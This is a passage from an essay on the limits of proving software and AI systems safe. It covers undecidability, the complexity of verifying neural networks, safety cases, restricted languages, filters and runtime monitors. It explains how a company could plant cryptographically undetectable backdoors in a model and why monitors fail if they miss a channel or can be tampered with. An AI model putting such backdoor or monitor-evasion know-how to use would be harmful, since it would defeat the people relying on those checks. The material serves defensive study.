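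For advanced AI, much depends on whether a verifier can certify any system worth having. Alfonseca and colleagues believe it cannot, which is why they dismiss restricted classes of programs. They may be right, but their belief is a prediction about engineering and does not follow from Theorem 1.

### Yampolskiy's case for unverifiability

A verifier that is sound in theory may still contain a bug. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) builds a broader argument on this, in which Rice's theorem is one of several obstacles. We can trust a proof only as far as we trust whoever or whatever checked it. The checker may be faulty, so it needs checking too, and so does the checker's checker. The chain typically ends with a human, whose inner workings nobody knows how to verify. Having a verifier check itself does not solve the problem, because an error might cause it to declare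 itself correct. Yampolskiy adds that hardware can fail and that some proofs are far too long for people to read, including one of 200 terabytes. He concludes that more effort can make us more confident in software, but never 100% certain.

Answering "don't know" does not prevent this kind of error, so Yampolskiy's argument supports the third step of the argument from undecidability better than Rice's theorem does. But it applies equally to the five-line pump program and to every theorem in mathematics. Yampolskiy accepts this and writes that his own argument is probably, but not certainly, correct. He also expects probabilistic methods of verification to give as much assurance as people are willing to pay for. If so, some doubt will always remain, but nothing in the argument prevents people from continuing to reduce it.

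Yampolskiy proposes that the more capable an AI system is, the less likely it is to be predictable, controllable or verifiable. He quotes Gerwin Klein, a specialist in formal verification, who said that a system with truly unexpected behaviour is by definition impossible to verify as safe, because "you just don't know what it will do". The interpreter is a counterexample if we take this literally, because we can prove that it writes only on its tape even though nobody can predict, in general, what it will write there.

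The trade-off may still hold as a rule of thumb, particularly for systems that act in the open world. Yampolskiy cites Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, who warn that it may be impossible even to identify which features of such a system's environment a verifier would have to model. This problem never arose for the interpreter, because its environment was a tape and a table of rules.

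## Does the theorem still matter for computers with finite memory?

The proof about the interpreter assumed a computer with unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, so Rice's theorem does not apply to them. If we fix the amount of memory in advance, a single algorithm can answer the questions about behaviour that are undecidable when memory is unlimited, but it may take longer to run than the universe will last.

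### Why finite machines escape

Suppose the pump's computer has n bits of memory, counting everything that affects its next step, such as its current place in the program. The computer then has at most 2ⁿ possible states. If it receives no new input, each state determines the next one. Within 2ⁿ steps it must return to a state it has already been in, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. We can therefore find out whether the program ever halts or orders an overdose by running it for 2ⁿ steps, because anything that hasn't happened by then never will.

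A pump that keeps receiving new weights needs a slightly different method. We list all the states and draw an arrow from each one to every state that some input could lead to next. The pump is safe if no chain of arrows leads from its starting state to an overdose. Since the list is finite, the search for such a chain always ends, even though the pump may run indefinitely.

The contradiction that ruled out a perfect checker came from a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. On a finite computer, this program needs enough memory to run the checker. A perfect checker for all programs with n bits of memory exists, but it cannot run inside one of them with a few bits to spare, because that would produce the same contradiction. The checker therefore needs at least roughly n bits of memory itself.

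### What the escape costs

One kilobyte of memory is 8,192 bits, which have about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations so far. At one operation per state, that is enough to check every state of about 400 bits, or 50 bytes. Searching every state is therefore infeasible for almost any real computer.

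We often don't need to search every state, because a particular program may allow a much faster method. If the pump stores a weight as a 64-bit number, testing every possible weight at a billion per second would take about 585 years. The three-sentence proof that the dose stays within 100 milligrams covers the same weights and takes a few seconds to read.

Complexity theory studies when such shortcuts exist for a whole class of problems. An algorithm counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is PSPACE-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PSPACE. Deciding whether a program with n bits of memory ever halts is PSPACE-hard.

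NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers are easy to confirm given the right evidence. One example is whether a short program without loops ever gives an overdose, since a single weight that leads to one confirms a "yes." The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any of them would solve all of NP quickly. Most computer scientists believe no fast method exists for NP-complete or PSPACE-hard problems, but nobody has proved this.

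Both labels describe worst cases. Gumbau Mezquita uses chess to illustrate how hard a finite problem can be, since nobody can examine all of its roughly 10⁴⁴ positions. But players learn early how to force a win with a king and queen against a lone king, and computers have solved every position with seven or fewer pieces. The labels also describe how the work grows as the problem gets larger, so strictly speaking they don't measure the difficulty of a single 8 × 8 board or a single pump.

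### An argument that finiteness does not help

Melo and colleagues hoped to escape undecidability by requiring AI systems to be finite and always halt. Gumbau Mezquita objects that the finite case is undecidable too. The objection relies on a theorem about first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and the relations between them. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can determine, for every sentence in this language, whether it is true for every finite collection of objects, whatever the relations between them.

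The proof reduces the halting problem to a question about finite structures. For any Turing machine M, we can write a sentence that describes a complete record of M's run as a grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each square of the tape. The first row shows the starting position, each later row follows from the one above by M's rules, and the last row shows M halted. A finite grid fitting this description exists exactly when M halts, so an algorithm that could tell whether a sentence is true in some finite structure would solve the halting problem. Deciding whether a sentence is true in all finite structures is just as hard, since that holds exactly when its negation is true in none.

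A computer could try every way of filling in a grid of any fixed size. The problem is undecidable only because the grid can be any size.

Gumbau Mezquita treats the finite structures as possible hardware configurations and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the question is decidable for any one fixed configuration, but argues that a self-modifying AI needs a guarantee that holds for whatever configuration it adopts next.

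But a civilization has particular machines, and if the largest has N bits of memory, checking every configuration of up to N bits is a finite task, even if an impractical one. The theorem applies only if the civilization wants a general method for issuing guarantees that cover machines of every size. Even then, it rules out only a single algorithm that works for all sentences, and particular sentences may still have easy proofs. For example, the capped pump program respects its limit however much memory the hospital buys. Like the argument from Rice's theorem, this argument uses a fact about all cases to draw a conclusion about the particular cases people face.

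Gumbau Mezquita adds that checking a single fixed configuration can be PSPACE-hard, and that some specifications would therefore require exponential time, on the usual assumption that PSPACE-hard problems cannot be solved in polynomial time. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the time required could grow faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. Gumbau Mezquita does acknowledge that only some specifications are this hard.

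### What verifiers can do with neural networks

Complexity matters most for neural networks, because most advanced AI systems are built from them. A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives. In a common design called a ReLU network, the neuron then replaces a negative result with zero. Developers set the weights, which are the network's main parameters, by training the network on examples instead of writing rules by hand. A simple network of this kind has no loops, so its computation always finishes.

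We can verify a ReLU network exactly by dividing the problem into cases. For a given input, each neuron either passes its sum on or outputs zero. Once we know which neurons do which, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can determine whether that formula ever breaks the specification. But a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, cases.

No method is likely to avoid this kind of growth in every case. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether some input makes a ReLU network violate a given specification is NP-complete. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) builds a broader argument on this result.

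The proof shows that a network can represent a logic puzzle. The puzzle is to find true or false values for variables that satisfy a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The network takes the variables as inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and signals when every condition holds. It also has to reject values such as 0.5, which it can do by computing x − max(0, 2x − 1). This is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and these puzzles are NP-complete.

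An annual competition gives a good picture of what verifiers can do in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on eleven teams and 24 sets of problems in the main track. The previous year's contest had eight teams and 16 sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems within the time limits, proving that the specification held in 1,982 cases and finding a violation in the other 1,182.

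The leading tools avoid checking most of the cases by computing bounds. They start with the range of each input and work out a range for each neuron in the first layer, then the second, and so on to the output. The resulting range always includes every possible output, but it may be much too wide. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, treating the two terms of x − x separately gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. When the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the tools split the problem into smaller ones and compute tighter bounds for each.

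The networks in Ladner and colleagues' report range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. One set of problems uses 45 small networks designed to compute how an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first checked these, some proofs took days and others never finished. In 2026 each tool had 116 seconds per problem. The largest network classifies photographs, and the task is to prove that slight changes to the pixels cannot alter its answer. Some problems allow only one pixel value to change, while others allow changes to as many as all 150,528.

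Progress on transformers, the design behind today's language models, is much more limited. The competition's two standalone image-classifying transformers have two and three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters each. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, has 96 layers and 175 billion parameters. The designers of the competition models kept them small and simplified one component because transformers are hard to verify. Both models classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The property to be verified is that a model's answer stays the same when each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its full range.

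People chose the problems to be challenging but often solvable, so the winner's 94% success rate is not an estimate for neural networks in general. For one set, the proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems about image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It ran out of time on 5% overall, and on 14% of the problems for one of the six networks. These networks had also been trained to be robust against small changes, which makes proofs easier to find.

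How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it is written. One entry in the competition takes a network and produces another that computes the same function but is harder to verify. A developer who wants a proof can instead train networks that are easier to verify, though they may be less accurate.

### When a transformer counts as Turing-complete

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It reads what it has already written before choosing the next token, so it can use the text much as a Turing machine uses its tape. Researchers have proved that several kinds of transformer are Turing-complete, but these proofs assume that some resource is unlimited, such as the length of the text or the precision of the numbers inside the network.

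Agarwal accepts that deployed language models are not Turing-complete in the sense that Rice's theorem requires, because they have finite precision and fixed context windows. The context window is the amount of text that a model can take into account at once. If it holds a million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the number of possible texts is finite, but it has about five million digits, so there are far too many to search. An agent that stores notes on other computers adds their memory to its own. The total is still finite at any given time, although the agent's owners can keep buying more.

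For ordinary deployed models, therefore, Agarwal relies on NP-hardness instead of Rice's theorem. The difference may not matter much to a developer who needs an answer this year. But NP-hardness rules out less, because a hard problem of a fixed size may still be solvable with a better method or a simpler design.

### The trilemma, and a verifier that reads the weights

Agarwal argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast for every system, although any two are possible together. An exhaustive method for ReLU networks is sound and complete but can take exponential time. A method that computes bounds once and stops is sound and fast but fails to certify some safe networks. A method that approves everything is complete and fast but useless, because it also approves unsafe systems.

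The argument has two parts. The first is the complexity result that if NP-complete problems have no fast solution, no fast verifier can be both sound and complete for all ReLU networks. The second, a "statistical barrier", is that a fast verifier can query a system on only finitely many inputs, and an unsafe system might give the same outputs as a safe one on all of them.

Agarwal illustrates the barrier with a simple family of systems. Each takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a fixed threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05, so that it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between those thresholds. A verifier that queries the system at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets the same nine outputs from both, so to be sound it would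 have to reject the aligned system too.

But θ is the system's only parameter, and a verifier that can read θ needs only one comparison to check whether it is at most 0.05. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, but the proof of the barrier assumes that the verifier can only query the system. The barrier therefore doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the weights.

Even a verifier restricted to queries could do much better in this example. It knows that the limit is 0.05, so it can query the system at 0.05. If the output is 1, θ is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. If the output is 0, θ is at least 0.05 and the verifier rejects the system, which is a mistake only when θ is exactly 0.05. Agarwal obtains larger gaps by choosing the limit after the verifier has chosen its queries.

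The paper also reports an experiment on a ReLU network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons. Its output should be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. A method that propagates bounds through the network once could certify 49% of this region but not 64% or more. Agarwal takes this as confirmation of the statistical barrier, but the barrier cannot explain the failure because the method reads the network's weights. The bounds may be too loose, or the network, which was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, may violate the specification somewhere. An exact method could easily check for violations, since 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 regions and the network is linear on each.

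The trilemma still holds, because the complexity result is enough to establish it. The trilemma implies that any fast, sound verifier must fail to certify some safe networks. A developer can accept this if the verifier certifies the networks they want to use.

Gumbau Mezquita makes a similar claim about testing, with a similar weakness. The paper describes a series of programs in which version t behaves correctly on every input up to t and wrongly on every input above it. If testers try only the inputs from 0 to t on version t, every version passes even though all of them are unsafe. The paper extends this to any verifier that judges a program by its behaviour on finitely many inputs, and claims that every verifier that finishes in finite time works this way. The proof about the capped pump program is a counterexample, since it covers infinitely many weights in three sentences. A verifier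 that read the text of version t would also find the instruction to misbehave above t.

The limits on querying do matter to people who cannot see the weights. A hospital that uses an AI model over the internet may be able to send it questions but not inspect its weights. A regulator may be in the same position unless the law gives it better access.

### When reading the weights is not enough

How much a verifier gains by reading a program depends on how much the program's text can obscure its behaviour. Boaz Barak and colleagues studied this in a 2001 paper on obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but its text reveals as little as possible. They considered a "scaled-down" version of Rice's theorem for circuits, which are finite programs without loops. Roughly, it conjectures that if a fast algorithm can decide a property of a circuit's behaviour by reading the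 circuit, another fast algorithm can decide it from the circuit's size and its outputs on chosen inputs.

If the conjecture is true, any question about behavior that can be answered quickly for all circuits by reading them can also be answered quickly without reading them. Nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that NP-complete problems have no fast solution. Reading can still be decisive in particular cases. Barak and colleagues constructed functions for which every program that computes them reveals information that nobody could efficiently extract by querying the program. The conjecture also doesn't rule out a builder writing circuits that are easy to understand.

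A dishonest builder can do the opposite. Suppose the hospital pays a company to train a network that classifies patients by risk. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how the company could add a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it control the result. In one construction, the company makes the network check for a digital signature, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce. If a patient's record contains a valid signature hidden in its less important details, the network gives whatever classification the company wants. Otherwise it works normally. Without the key, the hospital has practically no chance of finding such a record by querying the network.

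An engineer who inspected the network might notice the signature check. But for certain training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that survive inspection. The company runs the honest training algorithm but tampers with the random numbers it uses. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) defines "undetectable" to mean that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even given the full architecture and all the weights. The result depends on standard cryptographic assumptions, which are unproved but widely trusted.

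This also limits what honest companies can get certified. If the hospital's specification forbids what the backdoor does, a sound verifier never certifies a backdoored network. A verifier that is also fast can almost never certify an honestly trained network of the same kind, because otherwise it could tell the two apart. So some networks are safe, but no fast, sound verifier can be expected to certify them from their weights alone. This limit is much more practical than the one from the self-referential pump program, because these networks come from an ordinary training process.

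The hospital could still train the network itself, or supply the random numbers and check that the company used them. It may also be able to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives methods for this that build on an idea called random self-reducibility. For example, suppose the right dose from a pump is proportional to weight, and the network computes it correctly except at a few secret weights. To find the dose for a patient of 60 kilograms, the hospital picks a large random number r, runs the network on 60 + r and on r, and subtracts the second result from the first. Both inputs look random, so they are unlikely to hit a secret weight. The hospital can repeat the process with other random numbers and take the most common result.

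This works only because the hospital knows that the dose is proportional to weight, though it doesn't need to know the exact proportion. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues likewise need the correct answers to have a suitable mathematical structure. For one of their methods, the correct labels must be close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, roughly one that a few simple wave-like patterns largely capture. It is hard to see what similar structure the correct answers would have for a language model that answers arbitrary questions.

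### How developers assure frontier models now

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, support their safety claims mainly with tests. They measure how often a model produces forbidden content and employ red teams, people who deliberately try to make it misbehave. OpenAI, for example, reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. Agarwal points out that such figures describe behaviour on chosen tests and don't establish a limit on what the model might do elsewhere. According to the paper, all current methods of evaluating alignment provide this kind of statistical evidence.

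Some developers and researchers organise the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power have used safety cases for decades. For an AI model, they might argue that it lacks the ability to cause a certain harm, or that safeguards would prevent that harm, and cite test results for each claim. A safety case can include mathematical proofs, but nobody has proved that a frontier model as a whole will not cause serious harm. Developers would first need a precise specification of such harm, which has not been written.

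Tests can still justify a good deal of confidence if they resemble actual use. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests drawn at random from the requests it will receive, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 requests. But a model that handles a billion requests a day could still fail up to 300,000 times a day. Showing with the same confidence that failures are rarer than one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a failure.

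The calculation also no longer holds if somebody chooses the inputs to cause a failure. A network with a signature backdoor would almost certainly pass three billion random tests, but its maker could still trigger the backdoor at will. A developer who wants a stronger guarantee can try to prove something about simpler software around the model, such as a filter on its outputs.

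## Can a civilization build only programs it can prove safe?

A civilization could require a proof of safety, rather than tests, before running any program. Whatever method of proof it uses, it will refuse some safe programs as well as the unsafe ones, but this matters little if another program does the same job and has a proof. The real loss is the useful behaviour that no provably safe program can reproduce.

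Engineers who want a proof usually write the program in a form that makes the proof easy, rather than finishing the program first and looking for a proof afterwards. Often a tool finds the proof for them.

### Restricted languages

Most programmers follow a weak version of this strategy. A type system assigns a type, such as number or text, to each value in a program, and a type checker rejects any program that might use one type where it needs another. Suppose a pump program has a line that returns the word "none" instead of a number for any patient who weighs both more than 100 kilograms and less than 50. Most type checkers would reject the program, although no patient could trigger that line. The programmer can delete the line without changing what the program does.

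Types can also enforce the dose limit. The hospital could define a type called `Dose` and let only one function create values of that type. That function would reduce any number above 100 to 100. If the pump accepts only a `Dose`, every program that passes the type checker stays within the limit.

In a total language, every program halts. In Gödel's T, for example, the only kind of loop counts down by one from a given number. *Turing-Church thesis, constructve mathematics and intuitionist logic* (2021) quotes the computer scientist David Turner, who called this guarantee of halting "security" and contrasted it with "universality", the ability to express every computation, including some that never finish. Programmers chose universality in the early days of electronic computing. Turner thought it might be time to reconsider, since total languages can probably express nearly every program we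 need.

### Abstract interpretation and the Airbus programs

Abstract interpretation is a way of proving things about programs in ordinary languages. An analyser works out a range that is sure to contain every value a variable could take, much as verifiers do for neurons. Loops need an extra step. Suppose the pump smooths its sensor readings, which always lie between 0 and 100:

```
level = 0
while True:
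    level = (level + read_sensor()) / 2
```

After one pass, `level` is between 0 and 50, after two between 0 and 75, and after three between 0 and 87.5. Continuing like this would never finish, so the analyser jumps to a wider range, such as 0 to 100, and checks whether another pass could leave it. The average of two numbers between 0 and 100 is also in that range, so the range holds however long the pump runs.

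Astrée, an analyser that researchers in Paris began developing in 2001, applies this method to programs written in C. It looks for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or producing a number too large for the computer to store. The second kind of error led to the destruction of the first Ariane 5 rocket. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the tool proved in November 2003 that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 contained no run-time errors. The program had 132,000 lines, and the analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC.

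The A380's flight-control software was much larger, at about a million lines, according to a talk by Cousot (2007), a founder of abstract interpretation. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) reports that Astrée analysed this software in 14 hours with no false alarms.

A false alarm is a warning about an error that cannot happen. Suppose a program records whether a reading is zero, and later divides by the reading only if it was recorded as nonzero. The division is safe, but an analyser that tracks the record and the reading separately will warn about it. General-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations, according to École Normale Supérieure. Even a 1% rate would give engineers 1,000 false alarms to investigate in a program with 100,000 operations.

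Astrée avoids most false alarms because its developers built it for one kind of program. It tracks links like the one between the record and the reading, and it has special methods for the smoothing calculations common in flight control. It does not handle programs that request more memory while running or contain functions that call themselves. The French research agency ANR reports that, after four years of work, a version for avionics programs that do several things at once could analyse all of a 1.6-million-line example from Airbus, but still raised many alarms.

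The A340 proof shows that the program will not divide by zero, but not that it will steer the aircraft correctly. Engineers would need a much more detailed specification to prove that.

### Building from proved parts

In a 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from parts already proved to be aligned, combined only by operations that provably preserve alignment. Developers could build infinitely many aligned systems this way, even though no procedure can recognise every aligned system.

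This works well for halting. Each layer of a neural network does a fixed amount of computation, so any finite stack of layers halts. It works less well for the dose limit. If two programs each order at most 100 milligrams and a third adds their results, the patient may get 200. To apply the method to a language model, developers would have to find a property of its parts that ensures the whole model is aligned, and nobody has found one. Melo and colleagues leave this application for future work.

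Loops can remove the guarantee that a program halts. A language model produces each token in a fixed number of steps, but it might never produce the token that ends its answer, so developers limit the answer's length. An agent that calls the model repeatedly adds another loop, which needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues would require the whole system to reach a final state after a limited number of steps. They suggest allowing about 32 final states, few enough for human specialists to examine each one.

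Melo and colleagues' claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable holds only if the input length is also fixed, so that a checker can run the system on every possible input. There are usually far too many inputs to try, so they also propose a filter, in which a second program, the judge, examines each output before the system releases it. If the judge rejects an output, the system releases a substitute that the judge accepts.

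### A filter that loses no safe behaviour

The hospital's cap on the doses from its interpreter was a filter of this kind. The same few lines work for any pump program:

```
def filtered_dose(weight):
    amount = dose(weight)
    if amount > 100:
        return 100
    return amount
```

Here `dose` can be any program, even one nobody understands, as long as it can affect the world only through the number it returns. If `dose` is already safe, the filtered program behaves exactly as `dose` does. If `dose` runs forever, the filtered program does too, so it never gives an overdose.

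The hospital can therefore run only filtered programs without giving up any safe behaviour. It can easily recognise them by checking that their text ends with the right lines. Any sound verifier still misses some safe programs, but the hospital can add the filter to those and run the filtered versions. Rice's theorem prevents us from sorting all programs into safe and unsafe ones, but here every safe behaviour still has a provably safe program.

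Veldhuizen's *Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming* (2006) makes this argument for programs that write other programs. In the paper's terms, a restricted language "captures" a property if every program in the language has the property and every program with the property, whatever language it is written in, has an equivalent in the restricted one. An algorithm must also be able to decide whether a text belongs to the language. A language of filtered programs captures the property of never producing a forbidden output, although that property is undecidable.

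As with the interpreter, the cap doesn't make the dose right for the patient, and a child who needs 20 milligrams could still get 100. The hospital also learns nothing about the original program from the filter. To find out in advance whether the filter will ever act, the hospital would have to determine whether the original program is safe, which no algorithm can do in general. In a related result, Veldhuizen proves that rewriting a program in a language that captures a property, by steps that provably preserve the program's behaviour, is at least as hard as proving that the program has the property. He also notes that programmers would rather learn about a fault before running a program than have a filter hide it.

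### What a monitor can enforce

A filter that examines one output at a time would let a pump give 100 milligrams every minute. To limit the daily total, the hospital needs a monitor that records earlier doses. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies such monitors can enforce. His monitors watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break the policy. One of his example policies forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. To enforce it, the monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file.

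Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are policies that are broken at a definite moment in a single run and cannot be repaired by anything that happens later. An overdose is one such violation. A policy against leaking secrets generally isn't a safety property, because whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have done if the secret had been different. A monitor that observes only the actual run cannot determine this. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on messages, but that also blocks harmless messages.

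There are also safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce. Suppose the pump must answer every request within ten seconds. A monitor can detect that nine seconds have passed, but it cannot keep the tenth from passing. If the limit were ten program steps instead, the monitor could enforce it by halting the program after the ninth, but that would not help the patient.

Edit automata are monitors that can also suppress a program's actions or insert new ones. Researchers have proved that these monitors can enforce some policies that are not safety properties, such as a requirement that the pump eventually record every dose it gives. A monitor that can only stop the program cannot help if the program gives a dose and never records it. An edit automaton can hold the dose back until the program writes the record, or write the record itself.

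Each of these monitors has to see everything the program does that is relevant to its policy. Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, some deep inside the system, and a monitor that misses one does not enforce the policy. The program must also be unable to tamper with the monitor.

### Harm that a filter misses

Filters work for the pump because 101 milligrams is recognisably too much when the program orders it, but many harms become apparent only later. A program might recommend an investment that ruins a pension fund ten years from now, or write an essay that persuades somebody to commit a crime. The judge would have to predict these consequences from the output alone. If it can't, it must either let some harmful outputs through or reject every output it cannot classify, including many harmless ones. The result that filtering loses no safe behaviour then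 no longer applies. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

A filter can also do harm by withholding output. Melo and colleagues assume that there is always some output the judge approves of, which the filter can release. For a chatbot this might be a polite refusal. But a patient may die if the pump delivers nothing, and an aircraft in flight cannot safely switch off its controls. An edit automaton can supply a missing record because the record's form is specified in advance. To supply the right treatment, it would need the medical knowledge built into the program it monitors, and somebody would have to verify that as well.

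### Programs that must always answer

A filter also cannot guarantee that something will eventually happen, because it cannot distinguish a slow program from a stuck one. For example, the specification might require the pump to return a dose of at most 100 milligrams for every weight, with no deadline.

In this case, insisting on proofs does rule out some safe behaviour. Suppose the hospital has a procedure that numbers its approved programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each always returns a permitted dose. A programmer can write a new program that takes a weight n, runs approved program n on it, and returns 1 if the result is 0 and 0 otherwise. The new program also always returns a permitted dose. But it differs from program 0 on a weight of 0, from program 1 on a weight of 1, and so on, so no approved program computes the same function. The hospital has therefore lost a behaviour, not just one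 way of writing it. Veldhuizen uses this kind of argument to show that no language captures the property of always halting with a safe output, provided there are at least two safe outputs.

The hospital might compile its list by searching for proofs in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. The new program would still be safe, assuming ZF never proves that a program halts when it doesn't. But ZF could not prove that this program, or any other program that computes the same function, always returns a dose. The same construction works for any other set of axioms that proves no false claims about which programs halt and whose proofs a computer can check.

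However, the lost behaviours take too long to be useful. Suppose some program computed the new function in at most 10¹⁰⁰ steps for every weight. The hospital could add a counter that stops the program after 10¹⁰⁰ steps and returns 0, and a simple filter that keeps doses within the dose limit. ZF can easily prove that this version always halts and gives only permitted doses. The counter would never stop the program early, so this version would compute the same function, which is impossible because no provable program computes it. The same argument applies to any time limit that ZF can prove to be finite, even one that grows very quickly with the weight. Every program for a lost function must therefore exceed each of these limits on some inputs.

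### How much longer the programs become

A restricted language may also make programs longer, and Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that there is no computable limit to how much longer. *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014), a blog post about his result, explains that we can choose any total language and any computable rate of growth, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Some function can then be written in the total language, but its shortest program there is longer than its shortest program in an unrestricted language by at least that much.

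For example, an unrestricted program can run every program of up to a billion characters in the total language, then return a number larger than any of their results. It always finishes, because there are finitely many of these programs and each one halts. It might be a few thousand characters long, most of them for an interpreter for the total language. A program in the total language can also return this number, for instance by containing all its digits, but it must be more than a billion characters long, because the number is larger than anything the shorter programs return. Replacing "a billion" with a much larger number barely lengthens the unrestricted program.

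According to the blog post, the underlying reason is that a program in a total language has to contain the proof that it halts. Its example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. For positive whole numbers, we can find it by repeatedly subtracting the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal:

```
def gcd(m, n):
    while m != n:
        if m > n:
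            m = m - n
        else:
            n = n - m
    return m
```

This halts because each pass makes the sum of the two numbers smaller. In a language that allows only loops with a fixed number of repetitions, the programmer has to build that reasoning into the code, for example by making the loop run m + n times and do nothing once the numbers are equal. If both numbers are 600, the first version finishes immediately and the second makes 1,200 pointless passes. Better total languages can avoid much of this waste, but Blum's theorem applies to them too.

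A civilization that asks for proofs can run ordinary programs instead of using a total language, and keep the proof that each program halts in a separate file. *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (2026) notes that there is no limit to how much shorter this can make a program. The program that returns the huge number is an example, since we needed only a sentence to explain why it halts. Some programs will still need enormous proofs, but the computer doesn't have to work through the proof each time it runs the program.

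### Languages that cannot run themselves

The huge-number program also shows why a total language generally cannot contain an interpreter for itself. Apart from the interpreter, the program only needs to loop over a finite list of texts and find the largest result, which most total languages can express. If the language could also express the interpreter, it could express the whole program. That is impossible, because the program is short and returns a number that no short program in the language can return.

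There are exceptions, depending on what counts as an interpreter. In *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, Brown and Palsberg (2016) presented a self-interpreter for F-omega, a language in which every program halts. Many people had believed this was impossible, as Ding and Zhang recount in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*. The self-interpreter uses a special representation of programs, and F-omega's type checker rejects the self-reference that the classical proof needs. But *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (2016), a post on Mathematics and Computation, shows that the same definition allows a self-interpreter in almost any total language that can handle numbers and pairs. The post acknowledges that this result "abused the definition".

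A simpler solution for programmers who need an interpreter is to have it run a program for at most a given number of steps. Such an interpreter always halts, and a total language can express it. Greg Brown, in *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose*, describes a tool of this kind for Gödel's T. The tool stops when it runs out of "fuel".

### What useful software would lose

A step limit also deals with programs that nobody can prove will halt. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Nobody has proved this, so a civilization that insisted on proofs would refuse a program that repeats this rule until it reaches 1. It could accept the same program with a limit of a trillion steps, though the programmer would have to decide what happens if the program reaches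 the limit. For software that must keep running, such as an operating system, it is enough to prove that it handles each request in a finite time.

Undecidability therefore rules out very little useful software. Finding the proofs is the bigger difficulty. Veldhuizen warns that writing a program in a restricted language can take as much ingenuity as proving it safe, although programmers may find it less intimidating. Airbus could get its proof in 80 minutes partly because specialists had spent two years building an analyser for programs like its own, and because flight-control software has an unusually regular structure. A company with a million lines of ordinary office software might have to rewrite much of it before a similar tool could analyse it without false alarms.

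Whether the strategy allows advanced AI depends on what the civilization counts as safe. It could still run very capable systems while requiring proof that a model stays within its memory, sends messages only through a monitor and stops after a fixed time. If it required proof that a model's advice never leads to serious harm, it would have to switch off today's language models, because none has such a proof.

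## What about programs that other people write?

So far the hospital has run only programs that it wrote or ordered. When its verifier returned "don't know", somebody rewrote the program. A civilization also contains people who write programs for their own purposes. Some are careless and a few are hostile, and nobody can make them rewrite a program without some way to stop them from running the original.

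Rice's theorem rules out a checker that decides correctly for every program, and that limit matters again when other people write the programs. A builder can avoid writing programs that are hard to verify, but an attacker can write them on purpose. A sound verifier would still reject the unsafe ones. However, the attacker can search for bugs that make a real verifier unsound, and can exploit any screen that lets unfamiliar programs through.

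### A virus that consults its own detector

Fred Cohen gave the first formal account of computer viruses in the 1980s. As 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) explains, he defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly in an altered form.

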